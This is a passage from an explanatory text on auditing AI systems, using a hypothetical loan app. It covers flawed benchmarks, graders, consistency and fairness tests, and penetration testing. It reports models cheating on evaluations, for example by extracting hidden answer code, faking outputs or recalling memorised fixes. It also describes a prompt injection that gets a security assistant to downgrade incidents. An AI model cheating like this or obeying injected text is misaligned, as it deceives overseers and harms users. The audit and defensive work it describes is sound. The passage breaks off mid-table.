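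A panel works best on facts that already exist and only need careful checking, such as an applicant's household or income. Loan officers can judge whether SmartLoan-App treated an application sensibly, but they can't know whether the applicant will repay. If three officers working independently split on one application in five, the auditor can't treat the majority's view of those cases as a firm standard. The officers should give their verdicts before they see the app's score, or they may adopt it.

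Another option is to build a second model. IT auditors have long used a similar technique, parallel simulation, on ordinary software. The auditor writes a program that follows the same rules as the client's, runs the client's real transactions through it and compares the results. If the two programs calculate different interest on a loan, at least one of them is wrong, and the auditor can check the loan contract to find out which.

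For a learned model, the auditor trains a reference model, often a simpler one, and compares the two models' decisions. Suppose the reference model agrees with SmartLoan-App, the model under audit, on 930 of 1,000 loan applications. No contract specifies the right decision for the other 70. SmartLoan-App's decisions on them may reflect a real pattern that the reference model missed, or an accident of the training data. The comparison still saves work because the auditor can send those 70 applications to the experts first.

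The auditor shouldn't ignore the other 930 cases, where the two models agree. If SmartLoan's old records underrate people with irregular incomes, a reference model trained on the same records will probably underrate them too, and both models will give the same wrong answer. Having the experts examine a random sample of these cases gives some protection. Training the reference model on data from another source gives more, but the auditor may not be able to get such data.

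The auditor can compare the two models' decisions without labels, but needs labels to say that the reference model is more accurate. Those labels have all the gaps described above.

### Tests that reject correct work

Programming seems to avoid these difficulties, since a tester can run code and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems for measuring how well AI models repair software. Each problem comes from a real fault that developers have since fixed in an open-source project. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. Its change must then pass all of the hidden tests, which check whether it fixes the fault and leaves everything else working.

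*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of these tests, which covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems.

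In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three.

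The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to these 138 hard problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. That is still enough to distort comparisons between leading models, because the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left only about 95 problems unsolved. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had failed them, so the sample is well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but not those that accept faulty work.

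OpenAI had already tried to remove these kinds of fault in 2024, when it had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, leaving the 500 in this set. The later reviewers had an advantage because they could concentrate on problems where a strong model kept failing. Similarly, when a model repeatedly fails a case that looks easy, an auditor should examine the expected answer as well as the model.

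Some models had also seen the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on such material. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to the software version that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required. So a pass could mean that the model remembered the repair, and the same could happen when an auditor uses a public test set. She can avoid this by writing new cases and keeping them private, but she then has to check her own answers just as carefully.

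Before relying on an automated test, an auditor can try it on several outputs she knows are right, in different forms, and several she knows are wrong. If the test rejects a correct answer because of its wording, or accepts a wrong one, she can fix the test before it affects the audit.

### Language models as graders

A company's chatbot may give thousands of answers a week, far more than a panel of people can read. Auditors can give another language model each question and answer, along with a list of criteria, and have it mark the answer as acceptable or not. This makes large tests practical, but auditors then need to know how often the grading model is wrong.

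OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares model-assisted and human review. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. An automated filter marked 286 of 731 problems as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the same problems and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis.

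The agent review classed 200 problems as broken and the engineers classed 249, so the agent review missed at least 49 that the engineers considered broken. The gap was widest for tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all problems and the agent review in 4.1 per cent. Tests that are too easy are more worrying for an auditor than tests that are too strict, because they make a system look more reliable than it is.

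These figures do not give a general error rate for language models as graders. A researcher made the final decisions in the agent review, the engineers may have been wrong in some cases, and neither group reviewed the 445 problems that the filter had let through. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that about 30 per cent of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Grading is probably harder still when the criteria call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Answering an auditor's question about whether a chatbot's advice was fair to a customer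 is more like scoring an argument than checking a date.

She can measure her grader's errors by having experts mark a random sample of the same answers. Let $s$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, $f$ the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, and $q$ the share of all answers that it flags. The true share of wrong answers, $p$, is then:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the grader flags 78 of 1,000 answers. In the expert sample, it caught 75 per cent of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of right ones. The estimated share of wrong answers is therefore (0.078 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.04, or about 40 answers, roughly half as many as the grader flagged. The grader caught only about 30 of these.

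The accuracy of the correction depends on the expert sample. If 4 per cent of answers are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about eight wrong ones, too few to measure $s$ precisely. The auditor may have to add answers she knows are wrong, and these should resemble the chatbot's real mistakes. She should also avoid using the same model as both chatbot and grader. If the model learned the wrong cancellation deadline in training, it may give that deadline to a customer and then mark the answer as correct.

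Because of all this work, auditors may be tempted to test only what a program can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI tests in general tend to use clear-cut tasks for this reason, and so miss the messiness of real work. A chatbot audit designed this way would have hundreds of checks on dates and prices but hardly any on whether the chatbot understood the complaint.

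### Right results by forbidden routes

A correct result may not count as a success if the system broke the rules to get it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of code changes.

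METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of such cases can matter. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

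METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same set of attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the model came out roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

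Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as instructed. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The rule also depends on a second oracle to detect cheating, and that oracle can make errors. Any cheating it misses counts as a success.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026) reports results from CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. The rates ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, described how an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A grader who saw only the finished picture could easily accept it. Mazeika also said that instructions such as "Do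 your own work" sometimes help, so the rate an auditor finds depends partly on how she words the task.

If a company tells an agent to clear a list of unmatched invoices, the agent could find the missing payments or delete the entries, and the list would be empty either way. The auditor should therefore decide before testing which methods the system may use, and record its steps as well as its final output.

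## Checking consistency across scenarios

An auditor can use a consistency check without knowing what score a freelancer deserves, as long as she knows which way the score should move when an input changes. If she raises the freelancer's income by EUR 500 a month and changes nothing else, the score of 580 should not fall. If it drops to 560, at least one of the two scores is wrong.

### Metamorphic relations

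The technique is older than today's learned models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The program reports a route of length 34 from point c to point a, but in a large network it is hard to confirm that this is the shortest. If every connection runs both ways, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34. The reported route passes through point b, so the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must also add up to 34. In the example, running the program on these other routes exposes a programming error.

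Each of these rules is a metamorphic relation, which means a stated rule for how the output should or should not change when the tester changes the input in a given way. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write the general form as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

where $f$ is the system, $P$ is a relation between inputs and $Q$ is a relation between outputs. In the freelancer's case, $P$ says that two applications are identical except that the second has a higher income, and $Q$ says that the second score is not lower. The right answers must obey the rule even though nobody knows them. If the system's outputs break it, they cannot all be right. The check does not show which one is wrong. The 560 may be accurate and the 580 too generous, or both may be off.

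Rerunning the same inputs cannot reveal such a fault, because an unchanged credit-scoring model that gives 580 at the lower income and 560 at the higher one will give the same two scores every time.

Auditors can use several kinds of relation:

| Kind of relation | Change to the input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| No change expected | A customer asks "When can I cancel?" and then "What is the deadline for cancelling?" | The chatbot gives the same deadline |
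| Change in one direction only | The applicant's income rises by EUR 500 a month | The estimated risk does not rise, so SmartLoan-App's score does not fall |
| Logical coherence | The auditor asks how likely a borrower is to default within a year, and then how likely she is not to | The two probabilities add up to 100 per cent |
| Paired personal attribute | The stated gender changes from male to female | The decision stays the same |

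The paired-attribute test comes from research on discrimination, where it is called a correspondence audit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the method as submitting résumés that match in every job-relevant respect but differ in a signal of a trait such as race or gender. In a field experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with White-sounding names got substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

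Relations exist for agents too. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) suggests that, under well-defined conditions, changing the order in which a system calls its agents should not change the final answer. For an agent that matches invoices to payments, the auditor could shuffle the invoices and check that the matches stay the same. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) also covers relations for dialogue systems and for models that look up documents before they answer.

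### Carrying out a check

1. Choose the relation. The audit criteria and the risk analysis determine which relations matter. If the criteria require equal treatment of men and women, the auditor needs gender pairs. Terragni advises development teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their system, and that is a sensible number for an audit too.
2. Justify it. The auditor writes down why the right answers must obey the rule and looks for exceptions. A lender could reasonably say that a stated income of EUR 40,000 a month from part-time cleaning raises the risk, because it is probably false. She would then limit the relation to plausible incomes. She should settle such exceptions with the credit department before anyone sees the results, or every violation may turn into a new exception.
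3. Generate the pairs. She can take real applications and change one field. For free text, a language model can write the variants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives instructions for doing this with loan applications, in which the model writes one version where a concept is clearly present and one where it is clearly absent, with as few edits as possible and everything else constant. A person should still read a sample of the pairs.
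4. Set a tolerance. The auditor decides in advance how large a difference counts as a violation. She might ignore a change of two points in a credit score unless it also changes the decision.
5. Run both versions on the same model version with the same settings. If the output varies between identical runs, she repeats each version several times.
6. Examine the violations. She reads the pairs and separates real failures from faulty pairs and from differences that don't matter.

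Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks from 1,024 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The models violated the relations in 18 per cent of tests on average, and in up to 80 per cent for individual relations. When the group examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62 per cent were genuine. False alarms arise when a rewording accidentally changes the meaning, or when two answers differ but are both acceptable. If the 937 cases were typical, the true violation rate would be about 11 per cent. An auditor who reported the raw count would therefore attribute some of the test's errors to the system.

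### Resubmitting rejected applications

The auditor can also test SmartLoan-App's explanations by making the change an explanation specifies (for example, EUR 500 more monthly income or a mortgage EUR 50,000 lower) and resubmitting the application. The auditor doesn't need a theory of good lending for this test, because the explanation already includes the expected output.

Suppose she takes 200 rejected applications, each with an explanation that names two alternatives, one for income and one for the mortgage. The word "or" means that either change should be enough, so she tests them separately:

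| Change stated in the explanation | Approved | Sent to manual review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 190 | 7 | 3 |
| Lower mortgage | 172 | 18 | 10 |

The app approved 362 of the 400 changed applications, or 90.5 per cent. For the other 38, including the 25 that went to manual review, the statement that the app would have approved the loan was false. The auditor needs no tolerance for this test.

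Before she reports the 38 failures, she has to rule out mistakes in her own set-up. An income EUR 500 above the data provider's record may fail the app's verification, whatever the model would have decided, so she should either supply a provider's reply that matches the new income or enter the change after the verification step. If she lowers the mortgage debt by EUR 50,000, she should also adjust the monthly payment, because otherwise she is describing a household that could hardly exist. She also has to use the model version that produced the explanations.

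She can learn more by varying the size of the change. If many applicants would get the loan with only EUR 250 more, the explanations overstate the increase needed and may put people off applying again. If an applicant would get the loan with EUR 500 more but not with EUR 1,000 more, the app breaks the rule that a higher income must not raise the risk.

Even 400 approvals out of 400 would show only that the explanations describe the app correctly. The app could still have been wrong to reject those people.

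### A thousand pairs that differ in gender

Suppose SmartLoan-App has a field for gender. To test the fairness criterion, the auditor submits each of 1,000 applications twice, once with the applicant listed as a man and once as a woman. She counts automatic approvals and treats every other result as "not approved".

| | Approved as a woman | Not approved as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as a man | 570 | 30 |
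| Not approved as a man | 12 | 388 |

The decision changed in 42 pairs, a flip rate of 4.2 per cent. In 30 of them the app approved only the man, and in 12 it approved only the woman. It approved 600 of the male versions and 582 of the female ones, so the net gap is 1.8 percentage points.

She may want to know whether 30 against 12 could be an accident of the applications she happened to pick. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs that changed. If $b$ is the number of flips against women and $c$ the number in their favour,

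$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} \approx 7.7$$

If flips were equally likely to go either way, she would expect about 21 in each direction. A value above 3.84 would then occur less than 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.5 per cent of the time. She can conclude that the app tends to disadvantage women on applications like these, but whether 1.8 points is too much depends on her criteria.

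If the 42 flips had split evenly, with 21 each way, the app would approve as many women as men, and McNemar's statistic would be zero. The comparison of approval rates that Compact suggests would find no difference, even though the decision would still depend on the stated gender for 42 of the 1,000 applicants. If the criteria prohibit gender from affecting any individual decision, the app would fail with this split just as it does with 30 and 12.

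If a language model makes the decisions, some pairs will flip through random variation alone. The auditor can measure this by submitting the male versions twice. If 40 of the 1,000 decisions change between two identical runs, a flip rate of 4.2 per cent is no evidence that gender matters. The imbalance between 30 flips against women and 12 in their favour is still evidence, because random variation would tend to produce similar numbers of each.

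Counting decisions can also miss an effect that is not quite large enough to change one. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test that compares a language model's mortgage decisions for applicants with Black and White names and also measures the model's confidence. The model gives each of its two possible answers a score, and the margin between the scores shows how close the decision was. If an applicant's margin falls from 3.0 to 0.4 when the name changes, the decision stays the same, but the same name change might reverse the decision on a slightly weaker application.

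### Proxies for the changed field

SmartLoan could make every gender pair match by deleting the gender field. The model would then receive identical inputs for both versions, so no decision could flip. But it might still approve 62 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, as in the earlier example, because other fields, called proxies, are related to gender. The paired test misses their effect because the auditor changes only the gender field and leaves the proxies unchanged.

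One proxy might be the length of uninterrupted employment. To test it, the auditor could take 1,000 applicants without a career break, add a nine-month break three years ago, and leave their present job and income unchanged. Suppose 70 of them lose their approval. If 30 per cent of female applicants and 10 per cent of male applicants have such a break, and it affects them all equally, it lowers the approval rate by about 2.1 percentage points for women (30 per cent of 7) and 0.7 for men. The break would then account for about 1.4 points of the 7-point gap. This estimate is rough, but SmartLoan can use it to decide where to look for the source of the gap, which it could not do with the gender pairs.

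Proxies are harder to list in free text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' identity after identifying details had been removed. An auditor who swaps the name in a letter may leave other clues to the applicant's background in the text.

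### Earlier tests of wording, chess and legal decisions

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this kind of testing to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, with a method and tool called CheckList. They tried it on commercial services that label text as positive, negative or neutral, using customers' tweets about airlines, which nobody had to label first. When the result should have stayed the same, they counted a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

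| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Replace one person's name with another | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a negative phrase such as "You are lame" (fails if the result becomes more positive by over 0.1) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Those services are years out of date, but the experiment showed that the method could find new faults in products already in wide use. Microsoft's own team found many new faults in about five hours with CheckList, even though it already tested extensively.

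Fluri and colleagues applied the approach to systems whose individual decisions people can hardly judge. One was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing in the game, so the rating should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions and found that the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. A search that evolved positions towards larger disagreements found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. So a program can be excellent overall and still make rare, severe errors that a beginner would recognise, and a modest random sample would probably miss them.

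They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from real American records. They then made each suspect's record better or worse, for instance by changing the number of earlier crimes. A worse record should never improve a suspect's chance of bail. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail for the original record and granted it for a worse one.

Another of their tests used a model trained to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded one randomly chosen fact, the prediction rarely changed, and only when it had been close to 50 per cent. When they reworded the fact that the model gave the most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, even though they had checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. An auditor who reworded only random facts would have judged this model much more consistent than it was. To find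 the most heavily weighted fact, she would have needed access to the model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs.

### Coherent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Forecasts suit these checks well because the right answer doesn't exist yet. Fluri and colleagues asked two language models for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. They called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2, which for this check means that the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Strong violations occurred in 52.6 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9 per cent for GPT-4. Rewording a question produced them in 30.8 and 12.5 per cent of cases respectively. To measure random variation, they also asked the same question four times, and found that it explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

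They then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question first and answer both together. Strong violations on opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. A vendor that has tuned its system to an auditor's published checks may therefore have improved little else, which is a good reason for auditors to keep some checks unpublished.

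In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended this to ten logical rules and devised a better way to set the tolerance. If the error is measured as how far the two probabilities' sum is from 100 per cent, a model that gives an event 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent is ten points out, and so is a model that gives 89 per cent and 1 per cent. The second error is worse because the chance of the opposite event could be either 1 or 11 per cent, an elevenfold difference. If that is a borrower's chance of default, the lender cannot set a sensible interest rate.

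Their measure treats the probabilities as betting odds and calculates the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. For an event with probability $p$ and an opposite with probability $q$, it is

$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This gives about 0.010 for 50 and 60 per cent, and about 0.057 for 89 and 1 per cent. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58 per cent of opposites built from prediction-market questions and 52 per cent of those built from news articles.

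They also had questions with known outcomes, so they could check whether consistent forecasters were accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities were the best predictor of the score. Under this rule, the chance that a borrower loses her job, multiplied by the chance that she defaults if she loses it, must equal the chance that both happen. Across forecasters, violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The rule about opposites was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

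The high correlations come from a small group of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues also point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. They built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers until they were consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

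A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes the check on opposites perfectly and never reacts to a change of wording. If SmartLoan-App rejected everybody, it would likewise pass the tests that swap gender, raise income or change the wording. An auditor guards against this by including tests in which the output has to change. The mortgage test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* checks that approval rates rise with the applicant's credit score. The 400 resubmitted rejections serve the same purpose for SmartLoan-App, because an app that rejects everybody would fail all of them.

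### When the scenario is too simple

Most paired tests of language models use short, tidy scenarios. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the results hold when the scenario looks more like real work. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real IT résumés to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to invite the candidate for an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results over the four.

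In the simple version, four openly available models showed almost no racial gap in interview rates. Then the researchers added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

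Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused them, but the gaps stayed about the same size when that language was removed.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker with the same résumé. It treated their identical military background as transferable experience for her and a weakness for him. An auditor who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

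Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and instead included membership of a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, so removing names would not have made these decisions neutral.

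Their own scenarios were still simpler than real hiring and typically lacked a detailed job description. SmartLoan's auditor and the chatbot company's auditor would be safest testing with the production prompt, the real documents and the answer format the business uses. An artificial prompt may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

### Newer tests and the choice of instrument

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied the paired-résumé method to 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones. It used 24,024 pairs per model to test for racial bias and, for 13 of the models, 48,048 to test for gender bias. The direction of the bias reversed across model generations. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male ones. If a lender replaces its language model, last year's finding may be wrong about which group is disadvantaged.

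Other studies disagree about the direction or find no effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to Black male names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a test by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. They chose their 36 comparisons in advance, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

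The disagreement may come partly from how researchers ask the question. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the choice between rating applicants one by one and ranking them against each other mattered about as much as an applicant's group. In rankings, a model may favor whoever is listed first. An auditor who has to use rankings should run every pair in both orders, or she may report this order effect as a bias toward men.

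The same review also describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size of the measured bias, and even its direction, depended on the cue. An auditor who has tested only one pair of names therefore can't say much about the groups they represent. She needs several names for each group and at least one other kind of cue.

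Some effects are also too rare for a small test to detect. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 1,073 constructed résumés and nearly a million summaries written by language models. It found that changing the name could subtly alter the evaluation of the candidate in a summary, and that these small differences made later hiring judgements less stable. Many hiring systems work in stages like this. An auditor who tests only the final model, by giving it the same summary under two names, will miss any difference that arose when another model wrote the summary.

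### Deciding which cases are alike

All these tests assume that the two scenarios are alike in every way that should matter. The rules of chess prove this for the rotated chessboard, but when the scenarios describe people, somebody has to judge whether it is true, and others can dispute that judgement.

Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same cities, but they acknowledge that a college may indicate prestige, region or academic focus as well as race. A company could argue that its model had responded to one of those instead. The researchers' best evidence against this is that the gap between the colleges shrank when they neutralised signals inside the models that they had linked to race using a separate set of artificial examples.

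SmartLoan's auditor will usually have no such evidence. Suppose two applicants have the same job and salary, but one earned less last year because she was on parental leave, and the app gives her a lower score. SmartLoan may argue that the lower income is a relevant difference. The auditor may reply that the drop was temporary, does little to predict future repayment and affects mostly women. Testing more pairs would not settle this, because it would show only how often the app makes the distinction, not whether it should. The auditor can look for an answer in the law or the audit criteria. If neither provides one, she should report the relation and her reasons for it alongside the number of violations, so that a reader who thinks the difference is relevant can disregard that result.

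## Adversarial testing: from breaking into systems to provoking bad behaviour

In a consistency check, the auditor changes a loan application according to a rule fixed beforehand, such as adding EUR 500 to the income. An adversarial tester instead imitates someone who wants a loan he can't repay, trying whatever might work and repeating what does. The tester states assumptions about who this person is and what he can do. Penetration testers, who break into ordinary computer systems with the owner's permission, also decide before they begin who the attacker is and what counts as success, but Compact leaves both points open for SmartLoan-App.

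### What a penetration test establishes

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the method in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). Assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. They first agree the rules and goals with management, which approves the test in writing. Next they collect information about the target and compare it with databases of known weaknesses. Then they try to exploit the suspected weaknesses to check whether they are real. A successful attack often exposes new parts of the system, so they may go back and collect more information. Finally, they report the weaknesses, rate the risk and recommend fixes.

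The tester may play an outsider who knows little more than the target's internet addresses, or an insider with some legitimate access. At the agency that pays its suppliers through a payment application, she might play a clerk and discover that a clerk's account can also change suppliers' bank details. Scanning software would list this as a possible weakness. The tester instead changes the details of a dummy supplier and sends EUR 100 to an account she controls. Her finding then includes an attacker (a clerk with an ordinary account), a path shown to work, a consequence (money in the wrong account) and a repair (a second approval for changes to bank details).

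Such tests require a lot of skilled labour and can damage the systems they test, so NIST considers that testing once a year may be enough. That interval suits a payment application better than a language model whose vendor can change it at any time.

### Failure without a break-in

The clerk's account had a permission it should not have had. An AI system can fail even when every permission is correct and nobody has broken in, because an attacker can influence a model through the inputs it is supposed to accept.

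The best-known example is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text, so anyone who can write part of that material can try to make the model treat their text as an instruction. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct injection) or put it in an email, web page or document that the model reads later (indirect injection). An attacker who uses the indirect method may never use the system.

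NIST's guide covers SQL injection, an older, related attack in which a user types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) write in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that researchers have tried to build a similar separation into language models, but that in current applications it remains fragile and hard to verify over several steps.

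They therefore define penetration more widely, as the "feasible induction of AI-governed behavior" that violates at least one operational objective, under an explicit threat model. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system must preserve even under attack. AI-governed behaviour includes a model's direct output and anything else the model materially shapes, such as a summary, a ranking or a tool call. The threat model states who the attacker is and what they know and can reach. This definition covers an attacker who only sends an email as well as one who breaks in and replaces the model file.

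Allahbakhsh and colleagues would not call an ordinary error penetration. If an assistant overlooks a serious warning that nobody has tampered with, for example, that is a quality problem.

Random robustness testing also differs from adversarial testing. SmartLoan's auditor could add typing errors to 1,000 applications at random and count how many decisions change, which would show how the app copes with careless applicants. An attacker would look for a change that gets him a loan. As the chess experiment showed, a directed search can find many more failures than random sampling.

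People use "red teaming" more loosely, for almost any attempt to provoke unwanted behaviour. A red team might spend a week trying to get offensive text out of a chatbot without a particular attacker or business process in mind. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count such a result as a penetration finding once the tester shows a feasible path and connects the behaviour to a violated objective.

Much therefore depends on the objective, which the organisation usually writes itself. If a security team's objective prohibits only the closure of serious incidents, an attack that gets one delayed for six hours does not count as a penetration. An auditor should derive the objectives from her audit criteria rather than simply accept the organisation's list.

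### A test in six steps

Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their workflow with a hypothetical assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up known threats, recommends a severity rating for each incident and updates tickets. Human analysts approve any destructive action.

1. Define the objectives. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague to test. The example's objective is that no serious incident may be downgraded, closed or left out of escalation without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
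2. Map the behaviour. The tester lists everything the model does that affects the objective. Here this includes the summary the analyst reads, the recommended severity and any change to the ticket.
3. Identify the ways in. The attacker has no account and cannot see the assistant's instructions. But an intruder leaves traces such as file names, web addresses and email headers, and the assistant reads them when it examines the incident.
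4. Define failure. The assistant fails if, for example, it rates a serious incident below the level for escalation, omits signs of the intrusion or recommends closure despite the evidence. A clumsy sentence in the summary is not a failure.
5. Run the scenarios. The tester first processes an alert without hostile text, to confirm that the assistant escalates it. She then adds text that presents the activity as harmless and processes the same alert again. Since the output can vary, she repeats the runs.
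6. Report the evidence. The report connects the attacker's action to the assistant's behaviour and the violated objective. It gives the conditions, the number of trials and successes, the impact and the repair. "The model was fooled" is too vague for a finding.

To repair the weakness, the security team could mark outside text as untrusted, restrict the assistant's tools, check its summaries against the original alert data and require an analyst to confirm every downgrade. Filtering out only the exact sentence that worked would leave the underlying weakness in place. Human confirmation helps less if the analyst sees only what the assistant includes.

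The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no tests of a real system. It leaves open how many successes a tester needs before claiming a penetration. It advises weighing a failure's frequency against its consequences, so a rare failure could still be serious in a system with a lot of authority.

### Two attacks on SmartLoan-App

The workflow can supply the details missing from Compact's example. The first test below concerns an applicant who misstates his figures. For the second, suppose SmartLoan has added a language model that summarises uploaded bank statements for the staff who review applications by hand.

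| | Misstated figures | Text in an uploaded document |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The app never automatically approves someone whose true figures would lead to rejection or manual review | The summary reports every missed payment on the statement, whatever else the document contains |
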